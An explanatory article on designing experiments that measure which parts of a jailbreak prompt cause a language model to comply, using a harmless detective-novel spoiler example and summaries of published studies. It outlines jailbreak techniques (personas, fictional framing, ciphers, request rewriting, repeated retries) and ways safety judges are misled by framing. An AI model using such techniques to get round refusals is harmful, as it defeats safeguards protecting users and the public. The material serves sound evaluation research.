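# How to Test What Makes a Jailbreak Succeed: Experimental Design and the Published Evidence

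## What it means for part of a prompt to cause a jailbreak

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a user's text, which is called the prompt. Developers train most public models to refuse some prompts, such as those that ask for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

Researchers who publish a jailbreak usually report how often it succeeds, but jailbreak prompts tend to change several things at once. A single prompt may give the model a character to play, set a fictional scene, lay down rules about the form of the answer and put the request at the very end. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the prompt as a whole works, but the character may have caused all of that success or none of it, or it may have helped only because the scene was there too. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment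 designed to do so.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot and instructs it never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is. That question is the *request*. Sent on its own, it is the *direct request*, which serves as the baseline. The chatbot refuses. The reader then adds a paragraph before the same question, casting the chatbot as a retired police inspector and describing a book club whose members have all finished the novel. This time the chatbot names the murderer. The added paragraph is the *wrapper*, and the inspector and the book club are two of its *components*.

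The *judge* that decides whether a reply counts as a success may be a person, another model, or a simple rule such as "the reply contains the murderer's name". The *attack success rate* is the share of requests or attempts that the judge labels as successes under a stated rule. In research on real jailbreaks, the outcome that matters is *harmful compliance*, an answer that gives the harmful help requested. Judges sometimes confuse this with a reply that neither refuses nor gives that help.

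Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put these parts into notation. They define a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a base prompt (the direct request) into a new prompt. Leaving the base prompt unchanged also counts as a transformation, so the direct request is one more condition in the experiment. The judge takes the reply and the base prompt and returns 1 or 0. The base prompt is included because a wrapper can change what the user is asking for, and the judge should still score the reply against the original request. For example, if the book club version produces a hint about the murderer, the reader has not got what the direct request asked for.

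They also argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and that two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Comparing the result of a single attempt with one jailbreak method to the best result from several hundred attempts with another has the same problem. So any definition of a component's effect has to fix the *attempt budget*, the number of queries, retries and turns an attack may use.

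### The effect of a component

Take a set of $n$ requests. For request $i$, let $p_i(1)$ be the probability of success when the prompt includes the component, and $p_i(0)$ the probability when the prompt lacks it and everything else stays the same. "Everything else" covers the rest of the wrapper, the judge, the attempt budget, the model's settings and the *snapshot*, meaning the fixed, dated version of the model. The component's effect on request $i$ is $p_i(1) - p_i(0)$, and its average effect is

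$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i(1)-p_i(0)\right].$$

If the inspector raises the chance of a spoiler from 0.2 to 0.5 for half the novels and does nothing for the others, the average effect is 0.15. This average depends on which requests are tested, so a different set of novels could give a different number. The average can also be zero when a component raises the chance of success on some requests and lowers it on others.

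Statisticians call this way of defining a cause the potential-outcomes account. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the difference between the outcome the unit would show under treatment and the outcome it would show under control. In most fields, researchers can observe only one of the two. A patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it, so doctors randomly assign many patients to the drug or a placebo and compare the groups.

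Most of this difficulty does not arise with a language model. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the seemingly obvious way to learn what a model might have written in reply to a different prompt, which is to run it again on that prompt. In a fresh conversation with any memory feature switched off, the first prompt does not affect the second reply. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) contains a harmless example. The study classified prompts as polite or not, generated the opposite version of each, and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time to compare the lengths of the replies.

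Most models generate text partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how much. At zero temperature, the model behaves, at least approximately, like a fixed function from prompt to reply. Above zero, each prompt has a distribution of possible replies, so a researcher has to run it repeatedly to estimate how often it succeeds. Beckers adds that changing the settings changes this distribution and so in effect changes the model, which is why the definition above holds the settings fixed.

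Researchers disagree about the random case. Some have argued that we can't determine what a model would have written on *this very occasion* without access to its sampling process. This dispute doesn't affect the average effect, which is the difference between two probabilities. It does matter when estimating what share of the successes with the inspector would have been failures without it. If a prompt succeeds 60% of the time with the inspector and 40% without, that share could be anywhere from a third to all of them, and the two rates alone can't narrow it further.

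A researcher who studies jailbreaks can test the same model both with and without a given part of the prompt, as many times as the budget allows. Running both versions is easier than making sure they differ in only one way.

### Text as a bundled treatment

Deleting the inspector from the example wrapper removes the persona, but it also removes perhaps forty words, some police vocabulary and a gruff tone, and it moves the request closer to the start of the prompt. If the model then gives spoilers less often, any of these changes could be the reason. Every change other than the loss of the persona is a *confound*, something that changes along with the feature under test and could explain the result.

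Political scientists encountered this problem earlier, in experiments that show people different speeches or advertisements. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a feature such as negativity a latent treatment. Researchers can change it only by changing the text, which may also change other features that nobody measured. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) makes the same point by treating the feature of interest and its confounds as functions of the same text.

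Randomization balances the readers who receive each text but not the other features of the texts, so it does not remove the problem. Fong and Grimmer show this with invented numbers for campaign advertisements. Negative advertisements lower turnout by 5 percentage points when they avoid policy (from 40% to 35%) and by 11 when they discuss it (from 50% to 39%). Half of all the advertisements discuss policy, so the true average effect is a drop of 8 points. But three quarters of the negative advertisements avoid policy, while two thirds of the others discuss it. An experimenter who assigns advertisements at random will therefore find turnout of 36% among people shown negative advertisements and 46.7% among everyone else, a drop of 10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points come from the difference in policy content, which the experimenter never measured.

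They show that the simple comparison gives the right answer only if the unmeasured features are distributed the same way across texts with and without the feature under test, or have no effect on the outcome. A forty-word persona passage fails the first condition for length, since every prompt that contains it is longer than its partner. The researcher then has to find out whether length affects refusal. Published work often skips this step. Of the survey experiments they reviewed from two leading political science journals, 66% used designs in which another feature of the text could account for the effect, and 97% used a single text for each condition.

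With language models, the incidental changes in an edit can affect the output as much as the intended one. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, which combines the variable of interest with the particular words used to express it. Such variables can still matter, and the same method detected a clear gender bias on a different task, guessing occupations from short biographies.

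Their figures count changes of answer in either direction, whereas a component's effect on jailbreak success is an increase or a decrease. If the wording varies from request to request, its accidental effects may cancel out in the average, raising success on some requests and lowering it on others. But in a typical jailbreak study, the researcher pastes the same persona passage in front of every request, so the peculiarities of its wording affect all of them. Testing more requests makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of that wording.

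Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each treatment. In their own experiment, on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of the passage under test and combined them at random with other arguments. A critic could have objected that the passage often mentioned dates, and that the dates caused the effect. Because the versions differed in their use of dates, Fong and Grimmer could measure the dates afterwards and adjust for them, and the estimated effect fell only from 5.2 to 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. With a single version, they would have had to run the experiment again. They also point out that when the treatment is text, every possible confound is in the text, so anyone who thinks of one can measure it.

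However, some things that change along with a component are part of it rather than confounds. Fong and Grimmer count the harsh tone of a negative advertisement as part of what makes it negative, and advise against adjusting for it. Police vocabulary is part of a police inspector in much the same way, since little of the character would remain without it. The forty extra words are a confound, because a researcher could use forty words for something else. What counts as part of the component depends on the claim, and a researcher has to decide this before running the test.

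The label may also be too coarse. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in the preprint of *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, imagine two candidate biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged. A coder who records only "mentions military service" would treat them as the same. The label "contains a persona" has the same problem, because it covers both an honest inspector and a corrupt one, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from both. Yang and colleagues draw on the causal inference literature to suggest handling this by defining the treatment more narrowly until its versions no longer differ in effect, varying the versions and showing that the effect is stable, or estimating an average effect over versions and stating that it is an average.

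### A prompt as a goal plus a framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) model a prompt as the product of a goal, which is what the user wants, and a framing, which is how the user presents it. They developed this model to detect disguised attacks, but it is also a theory of why framing works.

It runs as follows. The goal fixes a task, and carrying out the task has rewards and penalties on several considerations. The framing fixes how much weight each consideration gets. The model adds up the weighted rewards minus penalties and complies if the total exceeds a threshold that it acquired in training. Say that naming the murderer scores +2 for pleasing the reader and −3 for breaking the publisher's rule, with the threshold at 0. The direct request, which they call a "null framing", weights both considerations at 1, for a total of −1, and the chatbot refuses.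 If the book club raises the first weight to 1.5 and lowers the second to 0.5, the total becomes 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the chatbot complies. The goal has stayed the same throughout. (The rule as written gives one verdict per prompt, so a success probability between 0 and 1 requires some added randomness.)

Farzam and colleagues assume that goal and framing account for all the variation between prompts, and remark that relaxing this assumption would be straightforward. The assumption may matter little for a detector, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to attribute a jailbreak's success to one component. Framing in this sense includes persona, scenario, length, tone and the position of the request, so an experiment that varies the framing varies the whole wrapper around the request.

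It is also unclear whether a prompt's goal and framing can be separated at all. GPT-4.1 produced the paper's data by rewriting prompts, keeping the goal while changing the framing and vice versa. The paper concedes that the two are "not freely composable", since many pairs make no sense as a prompt. A component's effect on a request is defined only if the request makes sense both with and without that component. Researchers therefore have to exclude requests that do not fit a given scenario, and the average effect then describes only the requests that remain.

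Their measurements inside the models also support this. They trained a small network to split a model's internal activity into a goal part and a framing part. For Llama-3-8B, which framing a prompt used accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing part, and which goal it had accounted for 18%. The overlap could come from the rewritten prompts, the network or the language model itself, and they regard some overlap as unavoidable. Whatever the source, a researcher needs to check that each pair of prompts really has the same goal and different framings.

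### Three different questions

People who ask whether a persona "causes" a jailbreak may mean any of three comparisons. The success rates below are invented for the example of the chatbot with the inspector and the book club.

| Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 5% |
| Request with inspector and book club | 60% |
| Request with book club only | 58% |
| Request with inspector only | 40% |

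Comparing the full wrapper with the direct request tests whether the whole prompt works. Success is 55 points higher with the wrapper. Egami and colleagues liken comparing two complete texts in this way to the A/B tests that companies run on their web pages, and distinguish it from studying a feature within a text.

Removing the inspector from the full wrapper changes the result by 2 points, which shows how much the inspector matters inside this prompt. An experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change is called an *ablation*.

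Does the inspector work alone? Compare the inspector plus the request with the direct request: the difference is 35 points.

All three answers are correct. The inspector is effective alone but adds little when the book club is also present, because the book club already achieves most of what the inspector would. A persona can also do nothing unless a scenario accompanies it. Statisticians call any such dependence an *interaction*. An author who has only the first comparison cannot conclude anything about the inspector. An author who has only the ablation might advise a developer to ignore personas, which in this example would leave open an attack that succeeds 40% of the time.

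In the literature on text experiments, the average marginal component effect sums up a component's effect in one number by averaging it over the possible combinations of the other components. In the example, the inspector's average effect is 18.5 points if prompts with and without the book club get equal weight, and 5.3 points if nine prompts in ten include the book club. Egami and colleagues are explicit that the analyst chooses these weights, so a researcher who reports the single number has to report the weights with it.

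## Deciding what counts as success

A component's effect is the difference between two success rates, so it depends on what the researcher counts as a success. Suppose adding the inspector makes the chatbot reply with two paragraphs about police work instead of a one-line refusal, but makes it no more likely to name the murderer. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will record a large rise in the success rate. The inspector did cause that rise, but a researcher who reads it as a rise in spoilers will wrongly conclude that the inspector makes the chatbot reveal the murderer.

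Chouldechova and colleagues define the probability that a success rate estimates by specifying three things: a criterion for which replies count as a success, a distribution of requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. An experiment approximates the criterion with a judge and the distribution with a list of test requests, and either approximation can be poor. The criterion also has to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "the reply contains the word 'hibiscus'" is a precise criterion but has nothing to do with safety.

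They give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing, as their medical analogy illustrates. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that each measured rate be a good estimate of its probability. A larger sample does not fix a failure of either condition.

The choice of requests can undermine a test's validity even if the judge is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu, Liu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. Sent alone, the requests were scored as successes 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Of the ten requests in the political category, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A wrapper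 can't do much to raise the success rate on requests that the model would answer anyway, so a list like this makes every component look less effective than it is.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

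$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

If an old wrapper and a new one each have a 10% chance of success on every independent attempt, they work equally well. An author who allows one attempt with the old wrapper and ten with the new one, and counts a single success as enough, would still report success rates of 10% for the old wrapper and about 65% for the new one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), which reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. For each request, the first attack generated eight replies under each of 49 text-generation settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most harmful. The second attack generated one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once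 in 392 attempts.

To find out whether the settings themselves mattered, they reran the experiment with 100 requests and drew 49 replies to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies, however, rose steadily with temperature. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-reply rate rose too.)

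The same average success rate can give different best-of-ten rates, depending on how success is spread across requests. If 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 10%. If every request succeeds a tenth of the time, the average is still 10%, but the best-of-ten rate is 65%. Raising the temperature moved the model from something like the first case towards the second, as many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance to a small one. A wrapper component that only made replies more varied could do the same. It might have no average effect on a single attempt but still look like a powerful jailbreak under best-of-ten scoring.

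The direct request needs the same attempt budget as the wrapper for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no wrapper at all, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 published methods had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of what looks like the work of a clever wrapper may come from trying many times. (In attacks that run over several turns, each turn can add another chance.)

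Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If an attack never works but the judge wrongly flags 5% of failures, best-of-ten scoring will report a success rate of about 40%. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models. One of the methods makes small random changes to the prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for replies that the judge had wrongly flagged. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

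### Refusing, complying and being useful

A chatbot can respond without refusing in different ways. It might talk about the inspector's pension, which is only a *non-refusal*. It might name the murderer, which in a real jailbreak would be harmful compliance. Or it might confidently name the gardener when the niece did it, which complies with the request but doesn't help the reader. A component of a jailbreak can affect each of these outcomes differently.

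Keyword judges measure only whether a model refused, but researchers still use them because they cost nothing to run. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the main measure counts a reply as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and isn't an error message. The study labels about 215,000 replies this way and also reports results from a language-model judge. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It compares two judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. A keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of the failures as successes, while GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the successes.

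In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o-mini and discarded replies that contained refusal phrases. Human annotators then labeled 330 of the non-refusals, counting one as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely. Their results imply that only 73 of the 330 (22%) qualified. Two existing judging methods, both running on GPT-4o-mini, erred in opposite directions on the same replies. The method from Chu and colleagues' comparison would have given a success rate of about 92%, and the one from the StrongREJECT benchmark about 8%.

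Some of this disagreement is about the criterion for success. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial answers and unworkable instructions as harmful because they were labeling the model's willingness to comply. The JailMeter annotators required a complete answer. Both criteria are defensible, but a persona that makes a model willing but vague would have a large measured effect under the first and perhaps none under the second.

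How much a jailbreak reduces the quality of a model's answers depends heavily on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared accuracy on the plain questions with accuracy under 28 jailbreaks. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and some of Haiku's losses came from failing to decode it.

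These figures probably understate the loss for an ordinary user, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the model with each jailbreak and kept the best score, to find out what a determined attacker could get. The loss was larger on questions that need reasoning (21.8% on the most demanding set, averaged over all the models) than on those that mostly need recall (12.0%). In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40%.

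They also found that jailbreaks which added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A long component could therefore raise compliance while lowering usefulness. Suppose a model complies 50% of the time without the component and gets 90% of those answers right, but complies 60% of the time with it and gets 60% right. Compliance rises by 10 points, but the rate of correct harmful answers falls from 45% to 36%. If a researcher reports only one of these outcomes, that choice determines whether the component appears to help or hinder the jailbreak.

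### Drift from the original request

Some jailbreak methods add text around the request and also rewrite the request itself. They may restate it, split it into parts, or have another model keep revising it until the target stops refusing. A reader who cannot get the murderer's name might instead ask what sort of character tends to be guilty in detective novels. If the chatbot answers, a judge that sees only the rewritten question and the reply will record a success, even though the reply doesn't name the murderer.

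Huang and colleagues call this semantic drift. They retested their 11 methods on 12 models, four Llama and eight GPT, with a judge that scores every reply against the original request. Some methods had success rates far below those reported in the papers that introduced them. They attribute the gap to drift, since these methods typically rewrite the request. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models failed to follow complicated instructions and gave irrelevant answers.

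Drift may not account for the whole drop. Huang and colleagues prepared the attack prompts with either Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini and reused them on the other models, and a prompt tuned to one model may work less well on another. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to prepare new prompts for each target or check directly how far each rewritten request had moved from the original.

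If the judge doesn't score replies against the original request, a rewriting step may appear to cause jailbreaks when it actually replaces a hard request with an easy one.

### When the judge errs more often in one arm

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a fair comparison if it makes them equally often in every *arm*, meaning each set of prompts that share a condition, such as "with the inspector". Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success in an arm, $t$ the share of successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

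$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose a component has no effect, so the true success rate is 20% with or without it. The judge correctly labels 90% of successes in both arms, but it wrongly labels failures as successes 5% of the time without the component and 25% of the time with it.

| | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Successes the judge catches | 0.90 × 20% = 18% | 0.90 × 20% = 18% |
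| Failures the judge flags | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.25 × 80% = 20% |
| Measured success rate | 22% | 38% |

The experiment measures a 16-point effect for a component that does nothing, even though the same judge scored both arms. Even equal overall accuracy does not guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second.

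Unequal error is a particular danger in experiments on wrappers, because a wrapper often changes the style of the reply, and style affects judges' verdicts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies with human labels. One was a classifier trained to judge replies by the makers of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. The other three were general chat models prompted to act as judges. They were usually right when they flagged a reply, but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

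Gao then took harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, without changing the harmful part. Presenting the reply as dialogue from a novel reversed between 41% and 60% of the chat models' verdicts, and adding a one-sentence refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88%. No single addition reversed more than 1.5% of the classifier's verdicts. The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. Two of them had correctly flagged only 47 and 16 harmful replies, so their percentages are rough.

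This is a serious problem for a study of personas or fictional scenarios. If the inspector persona leads the chatbot to answer in character, a judge like these will miss successes mainly in the inspector's arm, and a real effect may go undetected. Error can also differ between target models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and up to 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Those numbers are low partly because Schwinn and colleagues used only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right.

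### Checking and correcting the judge

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies from every arm. The sample should include replies that the judge passed over as well as those it flagged, since a sample of flagged replies says nothing about how many successes the judge missed. With $t$ and $f$ estimated separately in each arm, a researcher can rearrange the formula above to recover the true rate from the measured rate $m$:

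$$\alpha = \frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

In the arm with the component, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20, as it should.

For judges that flag too much, Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are true successes). In the example, precision is 82% without the component and 47% with it, so the corrected rate is 18% in both arms. This removes the false effect, though both rates are slightly low because the method ignores missed successes. But a researcher who pooled the two arms would find a precision of 60% and corrected rates of 13% without the component and 23% with it, leaving a false effect of about 10 points. Researchers therefore have to estimate and report error rates for each arm. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise ask authors to report judge performance separately for each target model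 and jailbreak method.

Human labels can also be wrong. When Gao had two people check 80 of the altered replies, they disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators too. Blinding reduces some kinds of bias by showing the judge, human or automated, the original request and the reply but not the wrapper or which arm the reply came from. A reply written in a police inspector's voice may still reveal the arm. JailMeter suggests a partial solution. It extracts the passages that bear on the original request before reaching a verdict, which removes some of the style, although the step was not designed for blinding. On the 330 labeled replies, accuracy was 88% without extraction, 91% with one round, and 97% with the full procedure, which refines the extract repeatedly.

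People may reasonably disagree about some replies, or a single person may find both "yes" and "no" defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Researchers usually make each rater pick one answer and then choose the automated judge that agrees with the raters most often. But a person and a model that would both accept either answer may pick different ones when forced to choose, and the forced answers don't show which replies were ambiguous. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, this standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that let raters mark every answer they found reasonable. The tasks covered qualities such as toxicity and factual consistency rather than jailbreaks, and Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate how human raters would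 have responded if allowed to mark more than one answer.

They recommend adding a "maybe" option wherever possible, with a clear instruction to choose it when both answers are reasonable. In a jailbreak experiment, the researcher could then compute the component's effect twice, once counting every "maybe" as a success and once as a failure. If the inspector mostly produces half-answers, the two results will differ widely, and readers will see that the effect depends on whether they count half-answers as successes.

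A second judge from a different model family is a cheaper check, and it can cover every reply instead of a sample. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million replies, and one labeled 0.3% of them unsafe while the other labeled 4.4% unsafe. The study was about how success rates vary across requests, and that variation followed the same general statistical pattern under both judges. A researcher can likewise measure a component's effect with two judges to see whether it appears under both.

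*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) submits every apparent success to five judge models from five companies and counts it only if at least four agree. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one approved nearly every reply, so its vote added little information. The study keeps each judge's verdicts, so others can apply a different rule later. Because the panel sees only replies that a first judge has flagged, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover successes that the first judge missed.

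Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Schwinn and colleagues found some requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and consistently contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining one was much more likely than usual to misjudge it too. Judges from different companies can be misled by the same style of reply, and if a component of a jailbreak produces that style, their verdicts will all show the same false effect. Only human labels would expose the error, and only if they cover the arm in which it occurs. Researchers also have to allow for chance variation in a judge's verdicts between runs.

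## Chance variation and the number of trials needed

Suppose the chatbot gives the murderer's name in five of ten trials without the inspector and in seven of ten with him, a difference of 20 percentage points. Even if the true success rate were 60% in both conditions, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about half the time.

Chance enters a jailbreak experiment in several places. A researcher can measure each source of variation by changing it and holding the rest fixed.

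| Source | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Replies | Send the same prompt to the model many times |
| Judge calls | Have the judge score the same reply many times |
| Attack runs | Repeat an automated attack's search on the same request |
| Requests | Average the repeats, then compare the component's effect across requests |
| Wordings | Rewrite the component several ways and compare the effects |

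### How much replies vary

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without wrappers, to four open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed is the number that starts the random-number generator). Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged over the models, the five replies to a request received more than one label for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

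Some of these flips are between a refusal and a hedged answer. Across all 20 replies, Larsen measured a flip rate of 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% with partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% with partial compliance counted as refusal. Instability also depended heavily on the topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

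Even at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors cause this variation. Commercial models vary too. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

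Larsen tested only direct requests. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Most prompts got the same score all ten times. But for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75.

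The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of replies, as a best-of-ten success rate does, so a gap that wide doesn't mean the prompt works half the time. Angell and colleagues report both the mean and the maximum of the ten scores. The mean is the right one for measuring a component's average effect on a single attempt.

Larsen recommends at least three replies per request. On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply matched the majority label of all five replies only 90.3% of the time. The advice is good for classifying each request as safe or unsafe. It matters less for estimating an average effect, because chance errors on different requests tend to cancel. With many requests, one reply per request in each arm can be enough.

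### Judge calls and attack runs

Larsen also used the identical replies to check whether the judge, Haiku, labeled consistently. Haiku gave different labels to identical replies for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0.

To study repeated judging, Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks on five open models and scored the results with one of two Llama Guard safety classifiers. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the classifier labeled it harmful several times in a row. Raising the requirement from one harmful verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and classifier they tested.

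They conclude that a single verdict overstates success. But requiring the judge to flag a reply ten times in a row is a much stricter criterion, because a reply that it flags 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time. Averaging the verdicts instead would reduce judge noise without changing the criterion.

The paper's introduction and results section contradict each other on the effect of raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1. According to the introduction, this inflates success under a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to the results section, success fell by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, when a success required ten "harmful" verdicts. The results section is more plausible, because a judge that answers more randomly is less likely to return "harmful" ten times in a row. Under a single verdict, extra randomness could raise or lower the success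 rate. The verdicts stopped varying at temperature 0, but a judge can still make the same mistake every time.

These figures are all rough because the test sets were small. The results section mentions a set of ten prompts, in which one changed verdict moves the success rate by 10 points. An appendix instead bases its confidence intervals on 5,000 runs (1,000 prompts with five seeds each). But most of the reported rates and differences are multiples of 2 points, as they would be with 50 runs (ten prompts with five seeds each). At a 50% success rate, the appendix's method gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way for 5,000 runs, but 13 points for 50.

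The same caution applies to the measurements of attack runs. An attack that changes the prompt at random can produce a different final prompt on each run. Success rates differed between seeds by up to 20 percentage points for most combinations, and by 50 for one. With ten prompts, a 20-point difference is a difference of two successful prompts.

How much the judge contributes to variation in the results depends on what the researcher varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared models before and after further training, and had one judge score the same replies twice. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three different judges on 141 replies from a safety benchmark. The choice of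 judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular replies added 16.7%.

These findings are compatible, since a judge can be consistent with itself and still be much stricter than another judge. If a judge is equally strict in both arms, its strictness cancels out of the component's estimated effect, but disagreement between judges over particular replies may not. Money is therefore usually better spent on a second judge than on a second verdict from the first.

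### More requests or more repeats

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more requests and sending each one more times. The effect measured on a single request differs from the average effect because the component works better on some requests than on others, and because each arm's success rate comes from a limited number of replies.

Let $T$ be the variance of the true effects across requests. Let $W$ be the sampling variance of a single reply, added up over the two arms and averaged over requests. With $k$ replies per arm for each of $n$ independent requests, the variance of the average effect is

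$$\frac{T + W/k}{n}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this variance formula for paired comparisons with the same number of repeats in each arm.

If the inspector raises the chance of a spoiler from 31% to 69% for half of all detective novels and lowers it from 56% to 44% for the other half, the effects are +38 and −12 points. The average effect is 13 points, and each novel's effect differs from it by 25 points, so $T = 0.25^2 = 0.0625$. A reply that succeeds with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Adding the two arms' variances for each novel and averaging over the novels gives $W = 0.46$.

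With 60 requests and 10 repeats, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0625+0.046}{60}} \approx 0.0425,$$

or 4.25 points. With 600 requests and one repeat, it is 2.95 points. Both designs use 1,200 replies. Even unlimited repeats of the 60 requests would leave a standard error of 3.2 points, because they can't reduce the $T/n$ part.
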